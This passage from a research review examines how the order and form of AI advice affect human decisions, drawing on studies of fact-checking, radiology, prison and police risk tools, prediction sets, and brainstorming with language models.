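How much to disclose depends on the shape of V. Suppose half the statements have an x of 0.4 and half have an x of 0.6. If people see each statement's x, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they learn only that x averages 0.5, their accuracy is V(0.5). When V curves upward, the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is at least as high as V(0.5), so full disclosure is best. V might not curve upward if people stopped trying as soon as the AI seemed sure, and then a vaguer signal could work better.

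To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people in the United States each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification. V curved upward. When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI alone could do no better than chance. When that probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by accepting the AI's answer.

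The researchers then tested five policies on 2,000 other people.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people see the AI's probability on the rest | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| People decide every case and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 68.9% |

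The AI alone scored 73.3 percent. People improved on that, but only on the cases where the AI was unsure. On those cases, showing people the AI's probability made no detectable difference, so showing it later instead of earlier probably doesn't matter much either. The order of answers should matter most on the cases where the AI is confident, which the best policy leaves to the AI.

People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they overrated what they knew. About the statements they called definitely false, they were wrong 29 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while having people weigh the AI's probability properly would add only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own readings well but gave the AI too little weight. A hospital therefore can't assume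 its doctors make the same mistake as these fact-checkers.

The experiment had no human-first group. Agarwal and colleagues argue that collecting people's assessments would add almost nothing, because a statistical rule that combined them with the AI's assessments scored 75.3 percent, barely above their best policy. But participants gave those assessments after seeing the AI's probability. Judgments made before seeing it might contain more independent information, so the result does not rule out a benefit from asking people first.

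Automating the cases where the AI is confident also requires knowing how far to trust its confidence. Cho and Sun (2026) propose a method in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*: experts grade a sample of an AI system's answers, and their grades are used to decide which later answers the system can release without review. On questions about financial reports, the share released rose from 2.5 to 24.2 percent as the experts graded more answers, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong.

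As AI becomes more accurate, fewer cases are worth giving to a person. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which classified 86.4 percent of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy left 13.9 percent of cases to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They may also overstate what people still contribute, because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

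## Order in medical imaging and public risk tools

Manufacturers validate most radiology software for use either during or after the radiologist's own reading, so products usually come with a set order. The risk tools that prisons and police forces use typically give a rating first, and an official then confirms or changes it. Few studies of either kind of system have varied only the order.

### Four ways to use software that marks scans

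Radiologists call software that marks suspicious areas computer-aided detection. They name the workflows after the AI's place in the reading.

| AI's role | What happens | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The radiologist reads the whole scan, then turns on the AI's marks | Human-first |
| Concurrent reader | The marks are visible while the radiologist reads | AI-first |
| First reader | The radiologist starts from the marks, and in some versions checks nothing else | AI-first |
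| Triage | The AI's score decides how many radiologists read the scan, or how soon | Depends on whether they also see the AI's output |

According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, systems that let the radiologist check only the AI's results were not yet licensed for clinical use.

With the AI as second reader, the radiologist's final list contains what she found alone plus any of the AI's marks she accepts. If she sees the marks from the start, she may search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing. She should therefore find a little more, and take longer, when the AI is the second reader.

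### Sensitivity, false positives and reading time

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial with 36 ultrasound specialists, reported in *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*. Each specialist classified 709 images and video clips of fetal brains as normal or as showing one of nine abnormalities. They read about a third without AI, a third with the AI as concurrent reader and a third with it as second reader. Sensitivity is the share of abnormalities that the reader recognizes, and specificity is the share of cases without the abnormality that the reader clears.

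| | No AI | Concurrent reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 80% | 82% |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 81% | 82% |
| Specificity | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Median time per image | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |

The 2-point difference in accuracy between the AI workflows was statistically significant but fell short of Lin and colleagues' target of 3 points. They recommend the concurrent workflow because it is faster. Among the specialists, 22 preferred the AI as a concurrent reader and 14 preferred it as a second reader.

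Even the two-point difference may not come entirely from the order, because specialists who used the AI as second reader looked at every image twice, and nobody took a second look without AI. The trial also provides little evidence about false alarms in routine care, where nearly all fetuses are normal, because only 14 percent of its images were.

For lung nodules on CT scans, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (2023) reports a similar gap. In the two studies that compared the workflows directly, sensitivity was about 2 points higher with the AI as second reader, but reading took longer.

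The extra time is less certain in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review by Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) of seven lung-nodule studies published between 2010 and 2022. Compared with reading unaided, radiologists took an average of 78 seconds longer per scan with the AI as second reader and 11 seconds less with it as concurrent reader, but neither difference was statistically significant. The concurrent figure comes from only two studies, and its 95 percent interval runs from 499 seconds saved to 476 seconds added.

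AI also tends to add false positives. In four of the five studies that counted them, Singh and colleagues found between 0.05 and 1.86 more per scan with AI than without. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (2024) reports that when trained radiologists used AI concurrently, their sensitivity for nodules that required action rose by 5 to 13 points and their specificity fell by 3 to 6 points. But these figures compare reading with AI to reading without it, so they don't show which order produces more false positives.

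### When the marks are wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a well-known early experiment on wrong advice in imaging, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms with an AI's suggested rating in view. The ratings used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that the radiologists' performance depended significantly on whether the suggestion was right, whatever their experience. But the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out. The gap in performance between right and wrong suggestions therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice, as in the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues. The experiment also had no group that rated the mammograms before seeing the AI's suggestion.

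In a later mammography study, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer. This is more direct evidence of confirmatory search than the chest X-ray study gave.

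False AI marks seem to mislead the least experienced radiologists most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) told nine radiologists to examine the AI's marks before the original scan. Each radiologist also read the same 20 brain scans without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans contained a false mark. The three least experienced radiologists rated an aneurysm at the falsely marked spots "certainly absent" 19 times out of 30 without AI, but 7 times with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. The three most experienced gave the same number of "certainly absent" ratings either way.

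The AI was still useful, cutting average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds and raising overall sensitivity from 88 to 97 percent with no change in specificity. Among the beginners, sensitivity rose from 69 to 100 percent. A department that worries mainly about missed aneurysms might accept the extra follow-up scans. Kim and colleagues had no human-first group either, so they can't say whether the beginners would have resisted the false marks if they had read the scan alone first.

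Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's marks because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. This worry is separate from anchoring, and changing the order would not remove it unless doing so also changed who gets the blame.

### Screening with two readers

In many breast screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing the first radiologist with an AI. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw another reader's marks from the start. The researchers randomly varied whether those marks came from the AI or a colleague, and whether the radiologist knew which.

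Final decisions were right 80.8 percent of the time after the AI's marks and 85.0 percent after a colleague's, likely because the AI marked more healthy breasts as suspicious. Its specificity was 71.5 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the colleagues, and sensitivity was about the same for both. After accounting for whether the first marks were right, Sossavi et al. found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI's marks as after a colleague's. They interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI.

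The AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. The radiologists dismissed 63 percent of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 percent of those on harmless masses. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

The reviewing radiologists left many wrong first readings uncorrected, whatever the source. They let 201 of 394 false alarms stand and failed to find 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. None of them read the mammograms unaided, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway.

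The large screening trials used other arrangements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which the AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. The trial did not isolate the effect of order, because it changed the number of readers and added the AI's support at the same time, and no group received that support only after an unaided reading.

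In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists judged mammograms without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pools the results of these two trials with those of a Korean study, but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

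The trials also show that reading in an experiment can differ greatly from routine screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that MASAI's early recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, was 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without. Sossavi and colleagues estimated that the radiologists in their study would have recalled 17 to 21 percent of women in a normal screening population. Readers this quick to suspect cancer may also respond differently to an AI's marks.

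### RisCanvi and the officials who rarely disagree

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely inmates are to reoffend or to be violent in prison. The ratings inform decisions about temporary leave and parole. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate about every six months and record risk factors, and a statistical formula uses these to calculate a rating. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, describes two versions. The short one uses 10 factors and gives a low or high rating. Inmates rated high are then assessed with the full version, which uses 43 factors and can also give a medium rating.

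An official then confirms or changes the rating without first recording their own. Agudo and colleagues cite Saura and Aragó's finding that officials disagree with the algorithm 3.2 percent of the time. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan official says they agree with it at least 95 percent of the time.

Such a low rate of disagreement does not by itself prove overreliance, because it counts right and wrong ratings together and leaves out what the officials would have decided alone. The same 3.2 percent, or 32 changed ratings in 1,000, could reflect very different levels of reliance (the γ of Guo and colleagues). If the officials' own judgment would have differed from the algorithm's in 40 cases, they deferred in 8, and γ is 0.2. If it would have differed in 300, they deferred in 268, and γ is 0.89.

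Prison staff can be expected to agree with the rating to some extent, because they supply the risk factors and their view of the inmate is already part of it. Someone who thinks an inmate is dangerous may score the doubtful factors higher and then have no reason to change the result. Disagreeing also takes more work, because a second person has to approve any change.

Agudo and colleagues find the agreement troubling because RisCanvi's warnings are so often wrong. In data from a 2014 report, only 18 percent of the inmates it flagged reoffended. The same data gave a sensitivity of 77 percent and a specificity of 57 percent, counting medium and high ratings as warnings. These figures imply that about 11 percent of all inmates and about 5 percent of those rated low reoffended, so flagged inmates were almost four times as likely to reoffend as those rated low. An official who overruled every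 warning would have been right about most flagged inmates but would have cleared the 77 percent of reoffenders whom RisCanvi had flagged, so overruling helps only if officials can tell which warnings are wrong.

The newer audit leaves that question open because its figures describe the algorithm's output, not the officials' decisions. Dribia Data Research found that the full version gave a high rating to only 28 percent of inmates who later reoffended violently, and to 10 percent of those who did not, which leaves many errors for officials to catch. These figures may be out of date, since Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year.

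Spanish police use a similar system, VioGén, to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officers are trained to overrule its score when the evidence calls for it, but they accept the score about 95 percent of the time. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. These figures don't show whether officers would have judged the danger to be greater if they had assessed the women before seeing the score.

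The laboratory evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Most participants in the RisCanvi-like experiments refused to confirm the AI's planted errors, but the testimony in those cases clearly favored one answer, and evidence about an inmate's future is seldom that clear. A prison service could learn more by having officials record their own rating for a random sample of inmates before seeing the algorithm's, then tracking what happens to those inmates. Agudo and colleagues would go further and have the official judge first in every case, use the AI as a second opinion, and let another person or a committee resolve disagreements.

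### How affected people judge the order

Patients seem to prefer a doctor who forms a judgment before consulting AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first, 489 participants trusted the doctor's decision less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of the image or when there was no AI. The second, with 570 participants, also varied the timing of the AI's support. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale. Without AI, it was 5.17.

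| What the AI did | Doctor saw the AI's output with the images | Doctor assessed the images first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Timing made a difference only when the AI suggested a diagnosis. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and some wanted her to state her own view before seeing it. They were slightly more willing to follow her advice if she had assessed the images first (5.67 against 5.38), but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were about 25 years old on average and not real patients, and the stories didn't say whether the AI agreed with the doctor.

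By contrast, Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Who should be first?*, found that people considered a multi-stage decision process fairer when the AI came before the human. Ling, Shao and Cai (2026), in *Who Leads the Dance?*, found the same in three experiments on investments, product recommendations and promotions at work. The preference was stronger when the outcome was bad for the person or the AI seemed less capable.

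The results may conflict because they differ in who makes the final decision. The eye doctor makes it in either order, so assessing the images first only makes her more independent. In a staged process, putting the human first may leave the final stage to the AI. This fits Jiang and colleagues' explanation that when the AI came second, people thought it had more power than its abilities justified. Perhaps people want a human both to think independently and to make the final decision. Testing this would require an experiment that varied the order and the final decision-maker separately. Fairness and trust are also different measures, and neither shows which order gives more accurate decisions.

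Order may also affect blame. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75 percent said she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when she read it alone first and then again with the flag. She made the same mistake in both versions, but she read the scan twice in the second, so the lower figure could reflect either her independent first reading or the extra reading. Radiologists who feel legally compelled to follow an AI's marks might find it easier to disagree if they had a record of their own earlier reading.

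### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and some tools for predicting reoffending. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, and can disregard or reverse the output.

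Article 14 does not prescribe an order. A screen that shows the AI's rating first, with a warning about overreliance and a button to change the rating, might satisfy it, and so might one that asks for the official's rating first. The article's most specific procedure concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they don't have to form a view before seeing the system's answer.

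These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A researcher told AlgorithmWatch that the draft of the Act treated tools like RisCanvi as high-risk. But RisCanvi is a fixed statistical formula without machine learning, so it is uncertain whether it meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

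*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study that discusses RisCanvi and VioGén, argues that the oversight duty is ineffective in practice because efficient algorithms weaken officials' ability to decide for themselves. The duty has not taken effect, so this is a prediction based on how officials have behaved without it.

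## When the AI chooses which options the person sees

An AI system can shape a decision without recommending anything if it draws up the list of options the person picks from. For example, X-ray software might give a doctor a list of diagnoses that leaves out the patient's tumor. She can still get the case right if the list is only a suggestion and she can enter a different diagnosis, but not if she has to choose from the list. Researchers who compare the two kinds of list call the binding kind "strict" and the suggested kind "lenient".

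### Why a shorter list can help

With a binding list, accuracy is the product of two probabilities:

accuracy = Pr(right answer is on the list) × Pr(person picks it | it is on the list)

A shorter list is more likely to leave out the right answer, but it also removes wrong answers that the person might have picked.

| Binding list | Right answer is on the list | Doctor picks it if it is there | Accuracy |
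|---|---|---|---|
| Every diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| A short list | 95% | 92% | 87.4% |
| The AI's first choice only | 85% | 100% | 85% |

A short list of diagnoses works better than a full list, which gives the doctor no help, or a single diagnosis, which leaves her just approving the AI's answer. This is because the short list removes mistakes she would have made but still lets her decide the cases where her judgment adds something. To match the AI when using this list, she would have to pick the right diagnosis at least 89.5 percent of the time when it was listed.

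If the list is only a suggestion, she can add a right answer that is missing, but she can also reject one that is there. If she finds the answer in 30 percent of the cases where it is missing, she gains 1.5 points. But if she also enters enough wrong diagnoses of her own to lower her accuracy from 92 to 89 percent when the list contains the right answer, she loses almost 3 points, and her overall accuracy drops to about 86 percent.

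### Narrowing the choice of actions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a binding list in a wildfire-fighting game. The method has four steps.

1. A trained AI scores every available action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
2. The system keeps every action whose score is within a chosen margin of the best.
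3. The person picks one of the actions that remain.
4. The designers try different margins with real users and keep the one that gives the best results.

Suppose five tiles of forest are burning, with scores of 1.00, 0.93, 0.70, 0.10 and 0. With a margin of 0.1, the player can choose any tile that scores at least 0.90, which leaves the first two. A margin of 0.35 lowers the cutoff to 0.65, which adds the third tile. For a given margin, the list is longer when the AI rates several actions about equally and shorter when one stands out.

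The real system also adds a small random boost to every score except the best, so the options sometimes include a tile just below the cutoff. This makes average results change smoothly as the margin changes, which speeds up the search for the best margin. The search algorithm tests a margin from each part of the range, drops the parts that do clearly worse than the best, splits each remaining part in half, and repeats with more games.

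In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 games on a map of 100 tiles. On each turn they put out one burning tile, while the fire spread at random to neighboring tiles. Tiles off the list appeared faded, and players could not select them.

With the best margin, around 0.1, players scored 29.65 percent higher than people playing without the AI and 2.31 percent higher than the AI playing alone. Scores in this comparison are negative counts of the tiles that catch fire, so presumably about 30 percent fewer tiles burned than when people played without the AI, and about 2 percent fewer than when the AI played alone.

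The gain over unaided players is less impressive than the 2 percent gain over the AI alone, because the AI was already far better than those players. The 2 percent gain was statistically significant and is evidence of complementarity. But Straitouri and colleagues chose the best margin using the same games they used to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate a small gain. They also note that they tested only one toy game and used the same margin in every situation.

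A margin of 0 practically reproduces the AI's choices, and a margin of 1 lets the player choose freely. So if the designers measure the results accurately, the best margin can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone. But a player may still lose a particular game because the list left out a tile she would have chosen.

### Prediction sets

For questions with one right answer, such as a diagnosis, researchers use a similar list called a prediction set. They usually build it with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set how unlikely an answer has to be before the system leaves it out.

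A hospital that wanted the right diagnosis to be on the list at least 90 percent of the time could take 99 films with known diagnoses and rank them, from highest to lowest, by the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis. If the correct diagnosis for the 90th film had a probability of 5 percent, the software would list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 5 percent. For a new film with pneumonia at 70 percent, heart failure at 20, "no abnormality" at 7 and a tumor at 3, the list would contain the first three.

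This gives a coverage guarantee:

Pr(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the hospital accepts, in this case 10 percent. The guarantee holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly wrong, because a worse AI produces longer lists. But it requires new films to resemble the 99 old ones, and it holds only on average over all films. If fewer than 10 percent of patients have a tumor, a list that never included tumors could still satisfy it.

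*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring people to choose from a set of options selected by the AI. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), the reason is that people allowed to choose outside the set need to know when to do so. Berger and colleagues found that people are poor at a similar task, telling right advice from wrong.

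Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people are more accurate when they must choose from the AI's set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as dog, chair and truck. People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time and the AI 84.8 percent. Some participants had to choose from the set, and others could also select "Other" and name any category. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate at every useful coverage level.

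Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez base their explanation on the answers of people who could select "Other". These people were seldom right when the set lacked the correct category, and when the set contained it, they were wrong more often than people who had to choose from the set. But some of the errors in the second case came from picking a wrong category in the set, which a binding set would not have prevented. A better test would compare how many right answers people gained and lost by leaving the set. The binding set had a clear advantage, but participants had only the photograph to go on. The advantage may not carry over to doctors, who often know something about a patient that the software doesn't.

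Suggested sets can also help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotions in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. They worked without AI, with the AI's three most likely answers, or with a prediction set of varying length. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

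People were more accurate with prediction sets than with the fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with prediction sets and 55.4 percent with fixed lists. The prediction sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, fewer than the fixed lists, and their length showed how uncertain the AI was. They did not consistently make people faster.

The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A set with one answer is a recommendation, so part of the benefit may come from ordinary AI-first advice rather than from narrowing the choice. People using the sets did better than both the AI alone and people without help in only one of the three tasks, the photograph task, where people without help were already more accurate than the AI. In the other two, the AI alone did better than people who used its sets.

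Participants chose an answer from the prediction set about as often as the sets were supposed to contain the right one. For emotions, for example, both rates were 92 percent. Participants seem to have taken the stated coverage seriously, but they didn't necessarily choose an answer outside the set when the set was wrong.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people labeled images, choosing from many more possible labels. On ordinary images, they did no better with prediction sets than with simpler displays of the AI's top answer or top ten answers, and sometimes did worse. The sets had an advantage on images the researchers had altered with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which made the AI less reliable.

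The two studies may differ because Zhang and colleagues displayed a probability next to each of the AI's top answers, whereas Cresswell and colleagues withheld probabilities from everyone. Some of the sets for difficult images were also very long. People given a set learn how often such sets contain the right answer, but not which answer in it is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore argues that the best way for a person to use a set is underdefined.

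### When the right answer is missing

A binding list can raise average accuracy and still cause some people to make errors they would have avoided without it. In the earlier example, the short list raises the doctor's accuracy from 75 to 87.4 percent, but omits the right diagnosis for 5 of every 100 films. If she would have diagnosed 2 of those 5 correctly by herself, the list causes those 2 errors.

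Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm, and measure it as

harm = Pr(person is right alone and the right answer is not on the list)

A hospital could estimate this before anyone used the software by checking which lists the software would produce for films that doctors had already read unaided. The formula assumes that shortening a list never makes a person miss a right answer that is still on it. No experiment can fully verify this assumption, because nobody can observe the same person making the same choice with two different lists. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can test, the formula gives only the minimum harm, and the maximum is often much higher.

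In tests with five image classifiers, every setting that left out any categories caused some harm. The settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded a 1 percent harm limit, so staying within that limit meant accepting lower accuracy. The measure counts all errors as equally bad, but a hospital would probably want a stricter limit for tumors than for harmless shadows.

Straitouri and colleagues also cite a study of a Google tool that provides sets of possible skin conditions. The tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't show how often the tool led them away from a correct diagnosis.

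The doctor can overrule a bad recommendation, but not add a diagnosis that is missing from a binding list. If she sees a tumor and the AI recommends "pneumonia", she can reject the recommendation. If she has to choose among pneumonia, heart failure and "no abnormality", she can't answer "tumor", however carefully she reads the film and whatever she knows about the patient. Answering first doesn't help, because even if she wrote "tumor" before the list appeared, she still can't select it.

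Omissions matter less in the wildfire game, because a player who can't reach a tile on one turn may be able to reach it on the next. Players can also see which tiles the system has excluded, because they are faded, but a doctor who is shown only a list of three diagnoses may not notice that anything is missing.

Adding "none of these" solves the problem by turning the binding list into a suggested one, but answers were less accurate with a suggested list in the photograph experiment. The person could instead draw up the first list. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method in which the person proposes a set of answers and an algorithm combines it with the AI's knowledge into a joint set. A safeguard against counterfactual harm limits how often the algorithm removes a right answer that the person proposed. With this method, the doctor's "tumor" would start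 on the list. All these calculations require a known set of possible answers, which open-ended tasks such as brainstorming don't have.

### One, two, four or six choices

The list of options can also affect how people feel about their work. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short videos, each ending in an emergency such as a low battery or an obstacle. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could select one, two, four or all six, and a simulated AI grayed out the rest.

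In the first nine emergencies, one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable. Participants with only one selectable action were therefore almost always right, and were more accurate and faster than the other groups. Averaged over all the emergencies, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six selectable actions. But an analysis of changes over time found that people with six choices started out about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two. The gap had almost disappeared by the ninth emergency, perhaps because participants had learned which actions worked.

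Having only one selectable action made people feel less autonomous, and the effect grew over the course of the experiment. On a seven-point scale, people with one action rated their autonomy 0.45 points lower than people with six after the first emergency, and 0.88 points lower after the ninth. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did, though they were no less motivated. The experiment took about 40 minutes, so it cannot show how months of such work would affect motivation.

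Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate. Faas and colleagues take this as support for the idea that autonomy improves performance. But participants learned after every decision whether they had saved the drone, and repeated success may have made them feel more in control.

The accuracy results are weak evidence about real systems, because the simulated AI always included a correct action when one existed. The first probability in the product was therefore always 1, so a shorter list could only help. If the AI had been right 85 percent of the time, people with one selectable action could not have scored above 85 percent.

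The findings on autonomy depend less on a perfect AI. People felt clearly more autonomous with two selectable actions than with one, and adding more made no clear difference. A designer could therefore rule out most actions without making people feel restricted. Faas and colleagues see this as useful where errors are dangerous, but they warn that designers could also use it to satisfy people with choices that have little practical effect.

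### The order of items on a list

Even when the right answer is on the list, its position may affect whether people pick it. The clearest evidence comes from fingerprint examiners. When they search a database for an unknown print, the software returns the most similar prints in ranked order, and the examiner decides whether any match. Some look very similar but belong to someone else.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the candidate prints before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. Because the shuffled order carried no information, differences between the prints can't explain the extra attention.

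*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police fingerprint unit that is considering hiding the similarity scores and shuffling the candidate list. Its examiners already analyze the unknown print before they see any candidates, so that they don't look for features just because a candidate has them. The unit says it needs more research before adopting the shuffling. If the software's ranking is accurate, shuffling discards useful information and may make examiners take longer to find the match.

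## Who proposes ideas first in open-ended tasks

A team inventing a product has to come up with options rather than choose from a fixed set, and the first suggestions can affect what everyone thinks of next. People who have seen an example may keep producing variations on it instead of exploring other possibilities, which researchers call idea fixation. This resembles anchoring on a number, except that the example influences which ideas come to mind.

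An example can also lead people to ideas they would not have reached alone. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), people using a tool built to encourage wide exploration looked at more distinct ideas than people using ChatGPT. One participant said a suggestion pointed in a direction they would never have thought of and led them to explore further. Earlier research on human examples is also mixed. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming reduced variety, and another in which early and repeated examples improved creative work.

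Bad ideas do little harm at this stage because, as *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) points out, people can discard them. What matters is how good the best ones are. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, then on average

quality of the best idea = average quality + spread × b(n) × √(1 − ρ)

The spread is the standard deviation of quality, and b(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n independent ideas typically lies above the average, about 1.03 for 4 ideas and 1.87 for 20. The correlation ρ is 0 if the ideas are independent, and close to 1 if they are similar ideas that succeed or fail together. If ρ is 0.7, the best of 20 ideas is no better on average than the best of 4 independent ones. A language model can therefore add many ideas and still help little if they are too alike. The formula assumes that people recognize the best idea.

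### Before or after three ideas of one's own

Qin and colleagues asked 60 people to write arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write and save at least three ideas before the software let them use GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 | 0.063 |
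| Similarity to GPT-4's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.007 |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.001 |

The paper's summary says that early use reduced the number of original ideas, but there was no statistically significant difference in the number of ideas or in how varied each person's ideas were.

The two groups also faced different requirements. Anyone in the second group who opened GPT-4 already had three ideas, so any they took from it were additional. People in the first group could ask for suggestions, submit three ideas and stop, as one participant did after seeing nine suggestions. This difference alone could explain the gap in the number of ideas. It could also explain much of the gap in similarity, because the second group could not have copied their first three ideas from suggestions they had not yet seen. As Qin and colleagues describe it,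 the similarity score also rises with the number of suggestions a person requests, even if the person copies no more from each.

People who started alone therefore had more material of their own, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 narrowed anyone's thinking. A better test would be to ask both groups for three ideas of their own, after showing one group the model's suggestions.

The results for autonomy and ownership are clearer, though people who had written three ideas unaided had good reason to feel that the work was theirs. People's belief in their own creativity fell from 5.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale if they had GPT-4 from the start, and hardly changed if they wrote first. One participant who had GPT-4 from the start said its speed made their own thinking feel pointless.

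### Before or after a team makes its choice

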